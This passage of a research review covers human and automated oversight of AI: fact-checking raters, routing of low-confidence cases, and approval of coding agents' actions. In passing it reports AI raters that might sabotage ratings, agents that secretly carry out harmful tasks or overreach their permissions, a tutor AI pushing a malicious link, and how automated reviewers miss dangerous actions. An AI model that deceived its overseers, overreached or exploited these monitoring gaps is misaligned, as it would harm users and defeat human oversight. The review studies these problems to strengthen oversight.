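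This is the best evidence for letting an AI clear routine scans alone, but it is a calculation, not a trial. It also leaves out any cancers in these scans that the radiologists missed too. Those would have gone undetected with or without the AI, but without counting them nobody can say how safe a "normal" rating is.

Norwegian data suggest that many cancers could appear after low-scoring scans in which radiologists found no cancer. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports AI scores for 1,254 cancers. Scores from 1 to 7 covered about two-thirds of all the scans in the sample and 135 of the cancers. Radiologists had found 26 of those 135 at screening. The other 109 were interval cancers, which appeared later, about four for every one found at screening. Some had probably grown since the scan, and the German AI may perform differently, so this ratio can't be applied directly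 to PRAIM. It does show that the cancers radiologists find in low-scoring scans can be a small part of the total.

MASAI's follow-up included interval cancers at every score, and the overall result was reassuring. But a radiologist had read every scan, so the result doesn't show what would happen if no radiologist read them.

The company can check its aid's "normal" pile more easily, because a second reviewer can reread a cleared answer, whereas confirming a scan result may require a biopsy. Suppose the aid clears 950 answers a day and two of them are bad. A reviewer who carefully rechecks 50 chosen at random will find a bad one every nine or ten days on average. The company would need several months of checks to estimate reliably how often the aid clears bad answers.

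### Reading without the AI after years of using it

Neither study tested radiologists' unaided skill before and after they began using AI. The Polish colonoscopy result makes this worth checking, but the Swedish trial was a poor setting for detecting a decline because its radiologists kept doing about half their sessions unaided. They rolled a die before each session to decide whether to use AI. In routine use, they might never work without it.

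The die also meant that the same 16 radiologists read the scans in both groups, so any loss of unaided skill would have lowered detection in the comparison group and made the AI look better. The published figures allow a rough check for such a loss. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, detection among the first 80,033 women was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it. The totals for the whole trial imply rates of about 7.2 and 4.5 among the remaining women.

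Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had learned to work better with the AI, which would explain the rise. The fall in the unaided group is based on fewer than 60 cancers and could easily be chance. A study could settle the matter by continuing the random assignment for several years and tracking how many cancers each radiologist finds in the unaided sessions.

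## Fact-checking AI answers with AI and human raters

Neither of the large breast-screening studies let the AI clear a scan without a radiologist. Researchers have tried letting an AI clear items on its own in a task much closer to the reviewer's job, checking whether the statements in an AI's answers are true.

AI developers depend on such checks to train models and to test whether finished models are accurate and safe. During training, they reward a model for answers that raters approve, so a rater who approves a convincing falsehood teaches the model to produce more like it. AI raters increasingly do this work, but Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-AI Complementarity* that developers still need people to help train the AI raters and check how well they perform. They also warn that a capable AI rater might one day sabotage the ratings.

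Their goal is complementarity, which means that a person and an AI together do better than either alone. If the AI is right 88% of the time and the reviewer 80%, a team that is right 85% of the time falls short of this goal. The team improves on the reviewer, but the company would get better results from the AI alone.

### Learning when to defer

Computer scientists call the general problem "learning to defer". In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a classifier to predict the answer and a "rejector" to decide whether the classifier or a human expert should answer. The training uses examples of the expert's decisions, because the best division of work depends on what that expert does well.

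The classifier with the best average score may not be the one that helps a reviewer most. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) analyses the benefit of training a model to cover the person's weaknesses rather than to score best on its own. If the reviewer is reliable on refunds but poor on medicine doses, she needs an aid that is excellent on doses, even if it does very badly on refunds.

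*Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) shows that earlier methods can fail to find a good division of cases between humans and AI even when a simple, error-free one exists. It also proves that finding the best division is NP-hard for simple linear models, so no known fast method solves every case.

Many systems therefore use a cruder rule based on the AI's confidence. In the simplest version, the designer sets one threshold and people get every case in which the AI's confidence falls below it, whether or not they would do better than the AI. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (2022) describes a classifier that handles most cases and a "deferrer" that sends the low-confidence ones to suitable experts.

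Let *s* be the share of cases that go to people, *h* the people's accuracy on those cases and *a* the AI's accuracy on the same cases. Compared with using the AI for everything, routing changes overall accuracy by:

*s* × (*h* − *a*)

The formula doesn't include the reviewer's average accuracy over all answers. She can be less accurate than the AI overall and still improve the result, as long as she is more accurate on the answers she receives.

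### 1,918 sentences from a chatbot

Jain and colleagues, then at Google DeepMind, took 1,918 sentences from answers Google's chatbot had given real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct.

The AI rater was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that had learned the task from human demonstrations. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict of accurate or inaccurate.

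To measure the AI's confidence, the researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded incorrectly formatted outputs, which left about 33 per sentence on average. They took the most common verdict as the AI's answer and the share of remaining runs that agreed with it as the confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 runs called a sentence accurate, the confidence was 0.61. These scores were fairly well calibrated, meaning verdicts with a confidence of 0.8 were right roughly 80% of the time.

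The human raters were 475 people recruited through Prolific, a website for online studies. The researchers selected them for general competence rather than skill in fact-checking. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. Each sentence had 5.5 ratings on average, and the majority vote was right for 80.6% of sentences (an appendix gives 84.7%). The AI was right for 87.7%.

People were better on the sentences that the AI found hard. The researchers gave them the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%. The gain from routing was:

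280 / 1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

This raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, a statistically significant improvement (*p* = 0.012). The raters got about 30 more sentences right than the AI would have. At the speed they worked, 5.5 ratings for each of 280 sentences take about 61 hours, or two hours for each extra correct sentence. That may be worthwhile for training data that shapes a whole model, but it would be expensive for a help service.

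A company with one reviewer would also gain less, because she has no colleagues to outvote her when she is wrong. In a second experiment, individual raters without help were right on 67.3% of the same 280 sentences, which puts the gain at only 1.0 point.

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences, so those results are probably slightly inflated. The result doesn't depend on that exact number, since a range of thresholds below 0.74 also gave better results than the AI alone. But nobody has shown that 0.62 would work well on another set of sentences or with another AI.

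### Ten ways to present the AI's findings

The second experiment tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it handled badly itself. The researchers divided raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without help. Another saw the AI's search results, and a third also saw the quotations the AI had selected as evidence. Six groups saw various combinations of its reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last group saw a "debate" made up of two AI-generated arguments, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it was not.

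The table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences. Changes are relative to raters who had no help.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence and reasoning, no verdict | Better | Possibly worse |
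| Verdict only | Better | Possibly worse |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Worse (about 45%) |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Worse |
| Debate | No clear change | No clear change |

Evidence was the only form of help that improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdict did best when the AI was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy of 69.8% implies that they got only about 45% of sentences right in those cases, compared with 61.5% for people working alone.

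The harm from showing everything is better established than the benefit from showing evidence. The drop in accuracy was very unlikely to be chance (*p* < 0.001). Evidence raised overall accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%, but its *p*-value of 0.023 was the lowest of nine comparisons, and one of nine could easily be that low by chance. Evidence may also have been harmless partly because it was often sound. The AI was counted as wrong whenever its final verdict was wrong, even if it had found the right web page and misread it.

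Whether to show a rater the AI's verdict depends on how often the AI is right. If the percentages in the table held for other sentences, a rater would do better with the verdict and reasoning than with evidence alone only where the AI is right more than about 74% of the time. But where it is right more than about 76% of the time, its verdict would be more accurate than hers. Showing her the verdict would therefore be the best choice only where the AI is right between about 74% and 76% of the time.

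This result supports the advice from control-room research that an aid should inform people rather than recommend an action, at least for the doubtful answers it passes to them.

The debate group got 64.9% of sentences right, significantly fewer than the evidence group. Jain and colleagues had not trained the AI to argue both sides, and raters had to read twice as much text as in the next longest condition, which may have led many to ignore it. A better debate system might improve accuracy.

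Paying raters more for accuracy didn't eliminate over-reliance either. In a related test, the researchers doubled raters' hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. On the sentences the AI had got wrong, people working alone did somewhat better with the bonus (67.1%) than without it (61.4%). But people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse on these sentences than people with the same bonus and no help.

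### The same raters with more practice

Jain and colleagues next collected enough evidence-assisted ratings to take majority votes. The majority was right for 84.5% of the 280 sentences, so the gain over the AI alone was:

280 / 1,918 × (84.5 − 60.5) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

This gives an overall accuracy of 91.2%, and the paper reports 91.3%. The improvement over the unassisted raters' 89.3% was significant, but it may not all have come from the evidence. The researchers opened this experiment to everyone who had taken part before, so many of the raters had more practice than those in the first experiment. There was also no unassisted group in this experiment for comparison.

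A later wave of experiments included that comparison. By then the raters had practised on this task and on other teams' fact-checking work, and their individual unaided accuracy on all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%.

| What practised raters saw | Effect on individual accuracy on the 280 sentences | Overall accuracy after routing |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 74.1% correct | 90.3% |
| Evidence | No significant change | 90.5% |
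| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | No significant change | 89.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | Fell to 70.0% (*p* = 0.004) | 88.9% |

Routing still beat the AI alone in every row, but evidence no longer produced a measurable improvement. Unassisted raters now reached 90.3%, halfway between 89.3% and 91.3%, even though each sentence had fewer ratings than before. Practice could therefore explain much of the improvement that had seemed to come from evidence.

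The raters may not all have improved, because the less able ones may have stopped taking part. Jain and colleagues also didn't compare raters who had mostly worked with an aid with those who had mostly worked alone, so the results don't show whether the aid caused deskilling. They do give the company a reason to repeat its tests, because an aid that helps a new reviewer could be useless to her a year later, and one that displays a confident verdict could make her judgments worse.

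### Nine datasets and a gain of 0.4 points

Fact-checking was a favourable case. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 questions from nine datasets. Some asked for facts that people could look up. Others involved logic puzzles, graduate-level science, long stories or conversations in which an AI might be deceiving its user. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and the 420 human participants again came from Prolific.

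The researchers excluded one dataset from the routing test because the AI had answered 98.3% of its questions correctly. They used 40% of the remaining questions to adjust the confidence scores and set thresholds, then tested the result on the other 952. This is fairer than testing on the same questions used to set the thresholds.

On the test questions, the majority vote of the human participants was right 49.9% of the time, and the AI was right 68.9% of the time. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, which is 0.4 points better than the AI alone, or about four questions. The majority vote was right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect router would have reached about 78%. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one they found, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

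The formula shows why the gain was so small. In the test set, 122 questions belonged to a group that the researchers had picked out because the AI's confidence was lowest. On these, people were right 35.2% of the time and the AI 37.7%. Giving them all to people would have changed overall accuracy by:

122 / 952 × (35.2 − 37.7) ≈ −0.3 percentage points

In Jain and colleagues' experiment, people scored almost 11 points higher than the AI on the low-confidence cases. Here they did no better than the AI, because many of the questions that were hard for it were even harder for people without specialist training.

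The questions about facts were an exception. On 20 low-confidence questions from the FACTS Search dataset, people were right 45% of the time and the AI 30%. The dataset has 180 test questions, so using people's answers for these 20 gives a gain of about 1.7 points. Routing did raise accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%, almost exactly the improvement that Jain and colleagues had found. The gain is only three questions, but it suggests that the kind of task made much of the difference. All the FACTS Search questions that people got right and the AI got wrong were simple ones that a single search could answer. Checking the date of a film takes only a search engine, so far more people can correct an AI about that than about organic chemistry.

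Routing failed for a different reason on the three datasets about deception. In one of them, SHADE-Arena, participants read records of AI agents at work, some of which had secretly carried out a harmful task. People and the AI disagreed on about 60% of the records, so good routing could have helped a lot. But across the three datasets, the AI's confidence was about as likely to be higher for a wrong verdict than for a correct one as the reverse, so changing the confidence threshold could not have fixed the routing.

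### Two kinds of help that added little

Xu and colleagues also tried two ways of helping people with the low-confidence questions. The first showed participants the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. This raised their individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%.

Most of the improvement came from questions the AI had answered correctly, where participants' accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On questions the AI had got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be chance. Xu and colleagues describe this as over-reliance, but on average people did no worse with wrong suggestions than with none. The result is disappointing mainly because a person who adopts the AI's correct answers adds nothing to routing, since the company could have taken those answers directly from the AI.

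In the second method, called subtask delegation, the AI divided a question into about nine smaller ones. It answered those it was confident about, left the rest, about a fifth, to the participant, and then combined the results. Individual accuracy was 26.3%, no better than without help.

This average combines very different results across tasks, although the numbers of questions are small. Delegation worked well for questions that required several searches, such as finding a politician who took up a post in the same year as two other events. On the low-confidence FACTS Search questions, the majority vote was right 55% of the time with delegation and 45% without it. On graduate-level science, its accuracy fell from 50% without delegation to 8% with it.

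Delegation answered all 17 questions about deception incorrectly. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link while giving gardening advice. The AI that divided up the task wrote ten questions about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. A company that asked its reviewer to check an answer one claim at a time could make the same mistake, because every claim might be true even if the answer as a whole misled the customer.

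### A larger test with newer models

People may add more when the AI outperforms them by less. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, chose tasks on which both people and AI make mistakes. They collected 3,957 questions from eight datasets and tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Jain led both this project and the one by Xu and colleagues, and has since left Google DeepMind for Sampura Research, a nonprofit that is trying to build better judges by combining people and AI.

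Shi and colleagues separate what a router could gain from what it could lose. The "opportunity" is the share of questions on which people are right and the AI is wrong, and the "risk" is the share on which the reverse is true. A perfect router takes all of the opportunity and none of the risk. Its gain over the better of the two is therefore:

min(opportunity, risk)

Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time and people were right 62.5% of the time. In 12.7% of cases, people were right and Sonnet was wrong (the opportunity). In 15.5%, Sonnet was right and people were wrong (the risk). A perfect router, which would choose the right answer whenever either Sonnet or people had it, would have reached 78.0%.

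The real routers fell far short of this. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, AI, type of human help and method of measuring confidence. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. This average slightly understates the routers' performance, because it gives a dataset with 58 test questions the same weight as one with more than 1,200. When all the test questions are pooled, the best rule for Sonnet and unassisted people raised accuracy from 67.0% to about 68%.

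Routing was again most promising on questions about facts. On FACTS Search, routing between Sonnet and unassisted people raised accuracy from 81.2% to 86.2%. With Gemini, which was already right 89.2% of the time, routing added less than half a percentage point. A router that helps with one model may therefore add little with a more accurate one.

The help in this study made people less accurate on questions the AI had got wrong, where they were most needed. One method showed them up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, without marking its preferred answer. On questions that Sonnet had got wrong, accuracy was 20.6% with this help and 36.7% without it. With a revised version of subtask delegation, accuracy on Gemini's errors was 21.8%, compared with 36.2% without help. The researchers could not confirm that they had assigned participants to the conditions at random, so some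 of the difference may come from who was in each condition. But the effect is large and appeared with both methods, and this time it does meet the definition of over-reliance.

Part of the harm occurred because neither assistant could search the web. The candidate answers reduced people's accuracy on FACTS Search by 26 points. People who could have looked up the answer seem to have chosen one of the candidates instead.

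Shi and colleagues also tried routing questions by their content. Xu and colleagues had noticed that people were good at spotting emotional manipulation, while the AI was better at spotting suspicious links and code. Shi and colleagues gave rules like these to a language model and had it decide whether a person or the AI should answer each question. This scored about a point lower than using the AI for every question, a difference that could be due to chance. The patterns from the first set of questions apparently did not carry over to the second.

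### Errors that never reach a person

Confidence-based routing can't correct errors the AI makes with high confidence. Jain and colleagues' figures imply that their AI made about 236 errors, of which about 111 were among the 280 sentences sent to people. People never saw the other 125, so overall accuracy would have been only 93.5% even if they had rated all 280 sentences perfectly.

Raising the threshold would have sent more of the 125 to people, but also many more sentences that the AI got right and people often got wrong. Above about 0.74, routing did no better than the AI alone.

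Some of these confident errors are easy for people to see. For one dataset in Shi and colleagues' study, Sonnet and human raters judged whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse because it was dangerous. In 39 cases, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, and the human raters were right. The router compared how consistent each side was and chose the AI when they tied, so it kept Sonnet's wrong answers.

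The company can't solve this by asking the aid how sure it is. It can recheck a random sample of the answers the aid clears to learn how often the aid is confidently wrong, and perhaps on which topics, but this won't catch most individual errors. If the errors cluster in one topic, such as refunds on sale items, the company can send every answer on that topic to the reviewer, however confident the aid is.

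A help service also can't use the published accuracy figures directly, because they weight approving a false sentence and rejecting a true one equally. If only ten answers in a thousand are bad, an aid that approved everything would be 99% accurate but catch no bad answers. The company should instead count how many of the ten bad answers get through and how many good answers the reviewer has to read to catch the rest.

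All three studies used online workers rather than specialists. Someone who knows the company's products may have a much larger lead over the AI on doubtful answers than a stranger with a search engine does. But current AI models are much better than the one Jain and colleagues trained, which would tend to reduce both the number of doubtful answers and the reviewer's lead on them.

The company can measure how much more accurate the reviewer is than the aid on answers where the aid has low confidence. It could take a few hundred of these answers, have her rate them without seeing the aid's verdict, and then investigate each one thoroughly to find out who was right. If she does no better than the aid, sending her these answers wastes her time, however low the aid's confidence is. The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, because a new model may have low confidence on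 different answers.

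## People who approve the actions of AI agents

When the raters in the fact-checking experiments made a mistake, a false sentence stayed marked as true. An AI agent also takes actions, so if a reviewer approves one by mistake, the agent can delete a file or send money to the wrong person. Suppose the company lets its help-service AI issue refunds, change orders and close accounts, but the reviewer must approve each action first. She has to judge what the action will do and whether the customer asked for it, and the agent waits until she answers.

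Many programmers already work this way, and most of the evidence comes from them.

### How a coding agent asks permission

A coding agent reads and edits a project's files and runs commands to finish a task that the programmer has described in ordinary language. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, which limits what it can reach on the computer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes Codex's default setting, in which it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands without asking. Before going further, for example to fetch something from the internet, it stops and asks the user. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the user can approve the action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was stricter at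 first and asked before running commands or modifying files.

Most of these requests are harmless, which wears down attention. Reading each one carefully takes time, and the programmer nearly always finds that it was fine. After a hundred safe requests, a programmer who approves the next one unread will probably be right. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

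Even a user who reads an approval request carefully may not learn much from it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents' handling of files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to go ahead without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but its effect depends on the script's contents.

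Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

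These programmers described their own behavior, so they are probably less careful than they said. Still, about three-quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. They try to save their attention for the requests that matter, which works only if dangerous requests look different from safe ones.

### Approval rates and catch rates

Anthropic earlier found that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests. The figure had risen to 97% by August 2026, when the company published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

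A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 98 of every 100 requests are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 98. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it sees. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, which suggests they can be critical when they have something worth reading. But people can reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, so the rejection rate for plans doesn't measure the same thing as the approval rate for requests.

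A better measure is how often people approve a request that they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. The researchers also gave the same commands to Anthropic's automated reviewer. The published totals imply these results:

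| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automated reviewer caught 89.0%. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands the reviewer missed, so having a person check everything the reviewer allowed would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%.

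These testers probably did worse than programmers would on their own projects, where a mistake could destroy months of work. Anthropic also published the result to justify a change to its product. Still, people would have to do several times better on their own projects to match the automated reviewer.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. This looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue also can't be the main problem, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

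Anthropic found a difference in the same direction in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own setting and an AI model graded the harm.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

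Approving each action is only one way to oversee an agent. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) also set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the result.

People seem to move between these methods as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

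Anthropic interprets this as users changing how they oversee the agent rather than overseeing it less. Someone who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. This interpretation is plausible, but the reasons for the interruptions make it weaker evidence of safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users were clearly steering the agent, but this doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous action in time. Those who reached 750 sessions may also have been more confident programmers to begin with.

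Interrupting an agent works only if the user can undo what it has already done. Programmers usually can, because they keep earlier versions of their files. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible, and gives emailing a customer as an example. The reviewer's agent writes to customers all day, so she would need to approve far more of its actions in advance than the eight in 1,000 that this rate implies.

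Agents can also stop themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. This helps when the agent detects that it is unsure, but it doesn't prevent an agent from confidently doing something the user never wanted.

### Automated reviewers for agents' actions

Anthropic and OpenAI have both responded to approval fatigue by having a second AI handle most approvals. Anthropic introduced its version, auto mode, in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and made it the default for individual and team subscribers in August. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that it later became the default on every plan.

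Auto mode allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project, which the user can review and undo later. Everything else goes to the automated reviewer, which receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the reviewer into a bad decision.

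The reviewer first makes a quick decision, with instructions to block the action if in doubt. If it would block the action, it reconsiders the case with more careful reasoning. If it still decides to block the action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. The user has to take over approvals after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

OpenAI's system is similar. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate it with 10,000 actions from the company's own use. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 of those and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

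| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable actions refused | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
| Overreaching actions allowed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

The two columns come from different tests, so they don't show which system is better. OpenAI's figure for refusals may make its reviewer look slightly worse than it is, because users sometimes approve actions they should have refused.

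Anthropic's 17% is based on so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It also reflects a choice to let more overreaching actions through in order to block fewer ordinary ones. The quick first decision missed only 6.6% of overreaching actions but would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. The second decision reduces the share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4%.

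In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the automated reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a programmer who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The programmer could have quickly settled the matter by saying what they meant, but the system didn't prompt them because it had already treated the request as consent.

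This suggests a better division of work than sending people whatever looks most dangerous. A machine is better at working out what a command will do, and the user knows what they wanted. The automated reviewer could therefore ask the user about any action that would be hard to undo and that they haven't specifically mentioned. In the help service, it would ask a customer who wrote "I'm done with this" whether they want to close their account or only end the chat.

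Neither company treats its system as a guarantee. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is sensible if people examine the changes closely, but the experiment with paid testers gives little reason to assume they will.

### Fewer requests, but no better decisions

Automated review could improve people's decisions by leaving them fewer requests to judge. Yan (2026) ran a small test of this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget, went beyond them.

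One group decided whether to approve each of 18 actions, seven of which overreached. For a second group, an AI approved eight harmless actions and asked people about only the other ten, including all seven that overreached. Overreaching actions therefore made up 70% of the second group's requests, compared with 39% of the first group's. The second group approved 46% of the overreaching actions and the first group approved 40%, a difference that could easily be chance. These results give no evidence that people paid more attention to a shorter, riskier list.

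The sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, so participants had little time to get tired, and eight fewer requests may have been too small a reduction to matter. The result does show that people approve overreach even when they are fresh. Some of the overreach seemed useful to them. In the first group, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Nobody had asked for the phone call, but a participant who welcomed it hadn't necessarily made a mistake.

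A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, telling the assistant to go ahead, ask each time or never do it. They let through 60% of the overreaching actions, more than either of the other groups. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they usually said yes. Their "never" rules stopped all 31 of the overreaching actions they covered. Rules can therefore protect people from hasty approvals, but only if people are willing to decide in advance instead of being asked each time.

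### Does overseeing agents degrade the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that overseeing agents tires programmers and also damages the abilities that oversight requires. Their argument has five main premises, and the evidence for them comes from different sources.

| Premise | Evidence from AI agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Agents make costly mistakes that neither advance testing nor a check of the finished work will reliably catch, so people must oversee them as they run | Reports of agents deleting data or making private data public | Studies of errors in other AI systems |
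| This takes more attention than people can sustain | Developers' interviews and users' accounts of approval fatigue | Research on automation bias, complacency and mental overload |
| Long use of automation weakens attention, judgment and skill | Mostly users' own accounts | Older experiments on automation, the Polish colonoscopy study and research on chatbots |
| People are therefore least prepared for the rare, unfamiliar cases in which they matter most | Little | Bainbridge and later research on operators who lose track of a system |
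| If developers train agents on people's approvals, careless approvals will teach agents to produce work that is easy to approve | None that shows the whole cycle | Research on chatbots that flatter their users |

The first two premises are fairly secure, and direct measurements from the experiment with paid testers support the second. Together they show that overseeing an agent is difficult. The further claim that it makes people worse at the job depends on the third premise, which has much less support from studies of agents.

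The third premise also does not fully support the conclusion, because the studies behind it mostly concern people who let automation do their work, while the conclusion is about people who check what automation does. A programmer's skill may fade because the agent writes the code, no matter who approves its actions. Careful checking might even slow the loss by making the programmer read code they would otherwise never see. To separate the two effects, researchers could give two groups of programmers the same agent for several months, have only one group review its actions, and then test both groups without the agent.

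Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people who wrote essays with a chatbot had weaker connections between brain areas while writing. But that experiment did not test how well people check an agent's actions.

The fifth premise describes a real risk, but it remains a prediction. A tired user could plausibly approve a confident, simple summary, the developer could count the approval as success, and the next version could then write more summaries of that kind. Developers can break the cycle by independently checking a sample of approved work before they train on it.

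### Three opposing views

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that people judge the pages a search engine returns but authorise the actions an agent takes, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The evidence on adaptation is mixed. Experienced Claude Code users changed how they worked, which favours the objection, but a third of the people in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they had become less careful.

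Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who expect better explanations and activity logs to solve the problem. But they point out that a tired person won't read an explanation closely and may trust the agent more because it gave one. Raters in the fact-checking experiments did rely too much on an AI's reasoning when they saw it. Better tools also can't give people time to rest or stop an employer from rewarding speed.

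The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once agents reliably share people's aims. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this relies on progress nobody has yet demonstrated, and that developers would be training such agents partly on approvals from people whose judgment had already declined.

A more practical alternative is to let a separate AI do most of the approving, which doesn't depend on the agents themselves improving. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks for properties that require no judgment. Anthropic's automated reviewer goes further by judging whether the user authorised an action, and it caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Someone still has to write its rules, measure its mistakes and handle the cases it passes on, but this is different work from approving hundreds of requests a day, and a company could give it to a few well-trained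 people.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 remedies. Few have evidence from people who oversee agents.

One option is to have people record their own judgment before they see the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), which found that interfaces designed to make people think first can reduce over-reliance on AI advice. They also note that people may like such interfaces less. In the mammography experiment described earlier, judging first made very little difference, so the benefit seems to depend on the task.

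This remedy is also awkward to apply to an agent, because a request to approve an action already contains the agent's answer. The reviewer would have to decide earlier. For example, before the agent handles a complaint, she could write down the largest refund she would accept, and the system could then stop the agent from exceeding it. Her limit would still apply if she later stopped paying attention, as the "never" rules did in Yan's study.

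Planted test cases come from airport security, where software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag and tells the screener afterwards it was a test. The studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite examine how well the results measure a screener's performance, so they are better evidence that planted cases can reveal poor attention than that planted cases improve it.

Planted cases could also bring some improvement. They make targets less rare, which should make them harder to miss, and noticing a failure makes people more alert. In Dissanayake and colleagues' programming study, that alertness seemed to fade after a single correct task, so the company might have to plant cases often. Bainbridge's warning that deliberate failures destroy trust is less of a concern here if the reviewer learns at once that a case was planted and that approving it did no harm.

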